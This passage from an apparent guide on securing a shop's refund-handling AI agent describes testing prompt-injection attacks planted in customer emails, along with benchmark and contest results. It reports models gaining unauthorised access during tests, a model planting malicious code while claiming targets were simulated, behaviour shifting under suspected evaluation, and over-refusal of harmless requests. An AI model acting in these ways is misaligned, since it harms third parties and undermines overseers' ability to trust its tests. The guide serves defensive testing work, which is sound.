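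The shop could also remove some of the work. In guidance written with agencies from other countries, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber-security agency, advises organisations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks. It also suggests reducing or eliminating low-value processes, which may be safer than automating them. If many customers email only to ask where their parcel is, a tracking link in every order confirmation would prevent some of those emails without an agent.

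**Narrowing the task** addresses H1 and H3. The agent could pass every claim above €200 to the clerk without a summary or recommendation, so the clerk would have no false summary to believe and no recommendation to approve out of habit. The clerk would handle these claims as they did before the shop used the agent. At ten minutes each, 20 claims a day would take 200 minutes, compared with 11 minutes for reviewing the agent's requests. To reduce this time, the shop could limit the change to refunds above €500, where a mistake costs most.

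**Accepting the risk** is reasonable for I3, but the owner should see the yearly figure. A goodwill budget of €300 a day allows payouts of up to €109,500 a year. The actual loss will probably be much smaller, because some of the stories are true and the whole budget will be spent on few days. If that is too much risk for the owner, the shop can lower the budget.

Khoo and colleagues suggest deciding which threats need explicit controls by setting minimum scores for likelihood and damage. An organisation then has to treat only the risks that reach both. In their research agent example, this cuts 38 applicable risks to ten. If the shop required at least "medium" for both, it would drop I2, I3 and H2. Dropping I3 might be sensible, since each case does little damage. But the shop rated the damage from I2 and H2 as high, and their low likelihood is only a first guess. It should keep treating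 both until it has evidence for that guess, especially as source labels and email templates take little effort to run.

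## How do you test whether the controls work?

The shop can turn each row of its threat-to-control table into a test. A tester writes down the effect the control should prevent, sets up a harmless stand-in for the asset, tries to cause the effect, and checks whether it happened.

To test D1, in which a planted command sends customer records to an outsider, the tester uses an invented customer as the stand-in, with a street that appears nowhere else in the shop's data. The tester emails the command to a copy of the inbox, gives the agent its usual task, and searches everything the test mail server sent for the street name. A leak may not appear in the agent's final answer or the filter's log. The search can also miss a leak if the data is encoded, as Singh and Srinivasa found, so the tester should read every message that went to anyone except the invented customer.

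The tester should count an attack as successful whenever it causes the forbidden effect. In the human contest in *The Attacker Moves Second*, an attack succeeded only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. That rule makes success harder for attackers, but the shop loses its €200 whether or not the agent also answers the customer.

### Keeping the stand-ins separate from the real shop

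A mistake in setting up a test can cause a real security incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and later found the fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed.

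The shop's test agent therefore needs a key that works only on a test version of the payment system, and a mail server that cannot deliver outside the shop. Before the first attack test, the developers can send a message to one of their own outside addresses and confirm that it doesn't arrive.

### Testing a rule without the model

A test of the whole agent can pass even if the controls don't work. If the model doesn't follow the planted command, it never proposes a refund, so the refund rule has no request to block, as in the test of the aiAuthZ gateway.

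The shop should therefore also test each fixed rule directly, with a short program that sends forbidden requests to the refund tool. The most useful requests are close to the limit. The tool should pay a refund of €200.00 and send a request for €200.01 to a clerk. It should also stop a second refund that takes the total refunded on an order past €200, even if both requests arrive at the same instant. This test can expose a common fault, in which the code checks both requests against the old total before it records either payment.

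### A legitimate task for every attack

A control that blocks every refund would pass every attack test for I1. The tester can prevent this by pairing each attack with a similar legitimate task. The control then passes only if the attack fails and the legitimate task succeeds.

| Threat | Forbidden effect | How the tester tries to cause it | Where the tester looks | Paired legitimate task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
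| I1 | The shop pays a refund it does not owe | An email with a planted command | Test payment system | An honest customer asks for a refund of the same amount |
| D1 | An outsider receives a customer's record | An email with a planted command | Test mail server | The customer asks for the same details |
| H1 | A clerk approves a refund on false grounds | A summary that misdescribes the photo | The clerk's decision | The same request with a photo that matches |
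| R1 | The shop pays twice for one kettle | The payment system pays but reports a time-out | Test payment system | A customer returns two kettles from one order |
| R2 | A record shows a return that never happened | A clerk asks for a refund before the item is back | Order database and scanner data | The same request after the scanner has recorded the item |
| R3 | More than €200 leaves on one order without approval | A clerk asks for a €600 refund while nobody is available to approve it | Total paid on the order | The shop owes three customers €150 each |

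The H1 test partly tests the clerks, so the shop should tell them that it sometimes adds invented requests to the queue, but not which ones.

Tests of AI models show why controls need to be tested on both malicious and harmless requests. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses too many harmless ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports the opposite weakness. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security work most often and refused malicious requests least often. A model can improve on both, as OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra. These results concern requests from users, but a filter for customers' emails involves the same trade-off.

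### How much a clean result shows

Suppose an attack succeeds in a share *p* of trials. The chance that *n* independent trials all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After 100 clean trials, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, ten planted commands a day would lead to about 110 successful attacks a year. The shop would need about 3,000 clean trials to lower the bound to 0.1%. One successful attack in 100 trials would raise the bound to about 4.7%.

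The same formula applies to the legitimate tasks. If all 100 go through, the controls could still be blocking up to 3% of legitimate work, or about 30 of the shop's 1,000 tasks a day.

The bound covers only attacks like those the tester tried. Running one email a hundred times shows how often that email works, but not how often a different one would. *The Attacker Moves Second* found that attackers who adapt to a defence do far better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

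### Success after one, ten and a hundred attempts

An attack's success rate on a single attempt understates the danger from an attacker who can keep trying. *Section 8*, an outside summary of the appendix to Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, gives a success rate of about 0.1% for one attempt. The rate within 100 attempts was 4.8% or 6.1%, depending on whether the model used extended thinking.

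An attacker's chance of succeeding over many attempts can't be reliably calculated from the success rate of a single attempt. When Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, 86% of attackers would succeed within ten attempts and practically all within 200. But VentureBeat reports a success rate by the 200th attempt of 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. This is probably because some test scenarios were easy to break, while nearly every attack failed in others.

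The shop should therefore report all three figures. It could write 20 scenarios, such as a false refund or a stolen address, and have a tester try each up to 100 times, changing the email after every failure. If the tester succeeded in none at the first attempt, one within ten attempts and four within 100, the attack success rates would be 0%, 5% and 20%.

If the tester broke none of the scenarios, the shop could conclude only that an equally persistent tester would break fewer than about 14% of such scenarios. This bound depends on the number of scenarios (20), not the number of attempts (2,000), because attempts on the same scenario are not independent.

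The relevant figure depends on the threat. A thief can send the shop a hundred emails for almost nothing, so the figure for 100 attempts is the right one for I1. The figure for one attempt is more relevant to a web page that the agent reads once.

### What model developers report

Developers publish test results for each model in a document called a system card. The table gives attack success rates from two developers' tests in July and August 2026. The Claude figures, from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, are for models using extended thinking without extra safeguards. The GPT figures are averages from OpenAI's tests of indirect injection, as reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

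| Model | Whose test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 31.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 3.70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 0.93% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 2.94% |

The two companies used different attacks and tasks, so their similar figures for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do not show that the models are equally safe. Direct attacks, which come from the user, succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time. A buyer who saw only that number would badly underestimate the risk of attacks through a public inbox.

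The September system cards report further progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an outside benchmark of indirect injection. Opus 5.5 roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test Anthropic reported, but Anthropic found it more likely than earlier models to follow certain malicious instructions.

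### What a public competition found

Outsiders can find attacks that a developer's own testers miss. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest that the security company Gray Swan ran in 2025, which mixed direct and indirect attacks in 44 scenarios. Gray Swan later held a contest for indirect injection alone, with the UK's AISI and several model developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 of the attempts succeeded.

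Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that called tools, as the shop's does, were the easiest to attack, with a success rate of 4.8%, compared with 2.5% for coding agents.

Again, attackers can break many scenarios even when few of their attempts succeed. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, and only one in 200 worked, but they still broke 13 of the 37 scenarios at least once. They broke all 37 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

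The headline rates also leave out some harmful actions. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final answer. Software checked the action by inspecting the tool call, and a language model usually judged the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its headline rate. The shop would count all of these, because it loses the same amount of money on a refund whether or not the agent mentions it.

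In other ways the contest was easier for attackers than real life. They could see the conversation before they wrote their text and knew which tool call to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as upper bounds for attacks on a single turn. Participants also chose their own targets, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. The paper's authors include staff of several companies whose models were tested.

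Dziemian and colleagues later ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. Those that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on the other models, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. An agent that resists old attacks collected from weak models may therefore still fail against attacks that beat stronger ones. Attacks also sometimes failed when repeated on the model they had originally beaten. An attack that works half the time has a 50% chance of failing in a single run but a 3% chance of failing in all of five runs, so the shop should repeat each test.

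Gray Swan has continued the contest, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week public bounty for injections against agents running in their production software. The bounty is closer to the shop's situation than a test of the model alone, but it doesn't test the shop's own refund rules or clerks.

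### When the agent suspects a test

Another weakness of tests for runaway behaviour is that a model that suspects it is being tested may not respond to an obstacle as it would in ordinary work. In December 2026, AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

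A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 gives some evidence of an effect, according to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of transcripts, the auditors' tools linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

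An agent that suspects it is being tested could behave better or worse than usual. It might leave a kettle's record alone, when it would otherwise have marked it "returned", because it expects a grader, or it might be more careless because it believes the whole shop is imaginary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran simulated versions of the July incident in which an agent tried to plant malicious code. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

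The shop should count a false "returned" mark in a test as a failure, regardless of what the agent wrote about being tested. If a test finds no failures, the shop should be less confident than the 3/*n* bound suggests, because the bound assumes that the agent behaves the same way in real use as in the test.

The direct tests of fixed rules avoid this problem because they don't involve the model. For the other tests, the tester can reuse old complaints with the names and addresses changed, since these look more natural than invented complaints. The tester can also run the same cases with and without an obvious sign that they are a test. If the agent behaves better when the sign is there, its good test results are weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary work. The daily comparison of order records with the warehouse scanner is still needed because it covers real tasks.

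### When to reopen the threat model

A test result applies to the agent that the shop tested. Five kinds of change should make the shop go back to its register.

| Change | Example | What the shop should reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | A spreadsheet shared with a courier | Another way for customer data to leave (D1, D2) |
| New data source | Product reviews | More strangers who can write to the agent (I1, I2, I3) |
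| New permission | Refunds of up to €400 without a clerk | The largest possible loss from I1, R1 and R3 |
| New model | A newer version from the same developer | Every result that depends on the model's behaviour |
| New recipient | A monthly report to an accountant | Who may read each record (D1, D3) |

A change of permission may need only a short calculation. For example, doubling the limit to €400 would raise the possible daily loss from €600 to €1,200 if the filter missed three injections a day.

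A newer model is not always harder to attack. In Anthropic's July test, moving from Sonnet 5 to Opus 5 would have raised the attack success rate from 0.93% to 3.70%. The shop should therefore keep using its current model version until it has repeated both the attacks and the legitimate tasks on the new one.

The shop has to update the register before it reruns the tests. If the agent starts to read product reviews, the old tests will still cover only commands planted in emails. The agent could pass them all without being tested on a stranger's review that contains a command to issue a refund.
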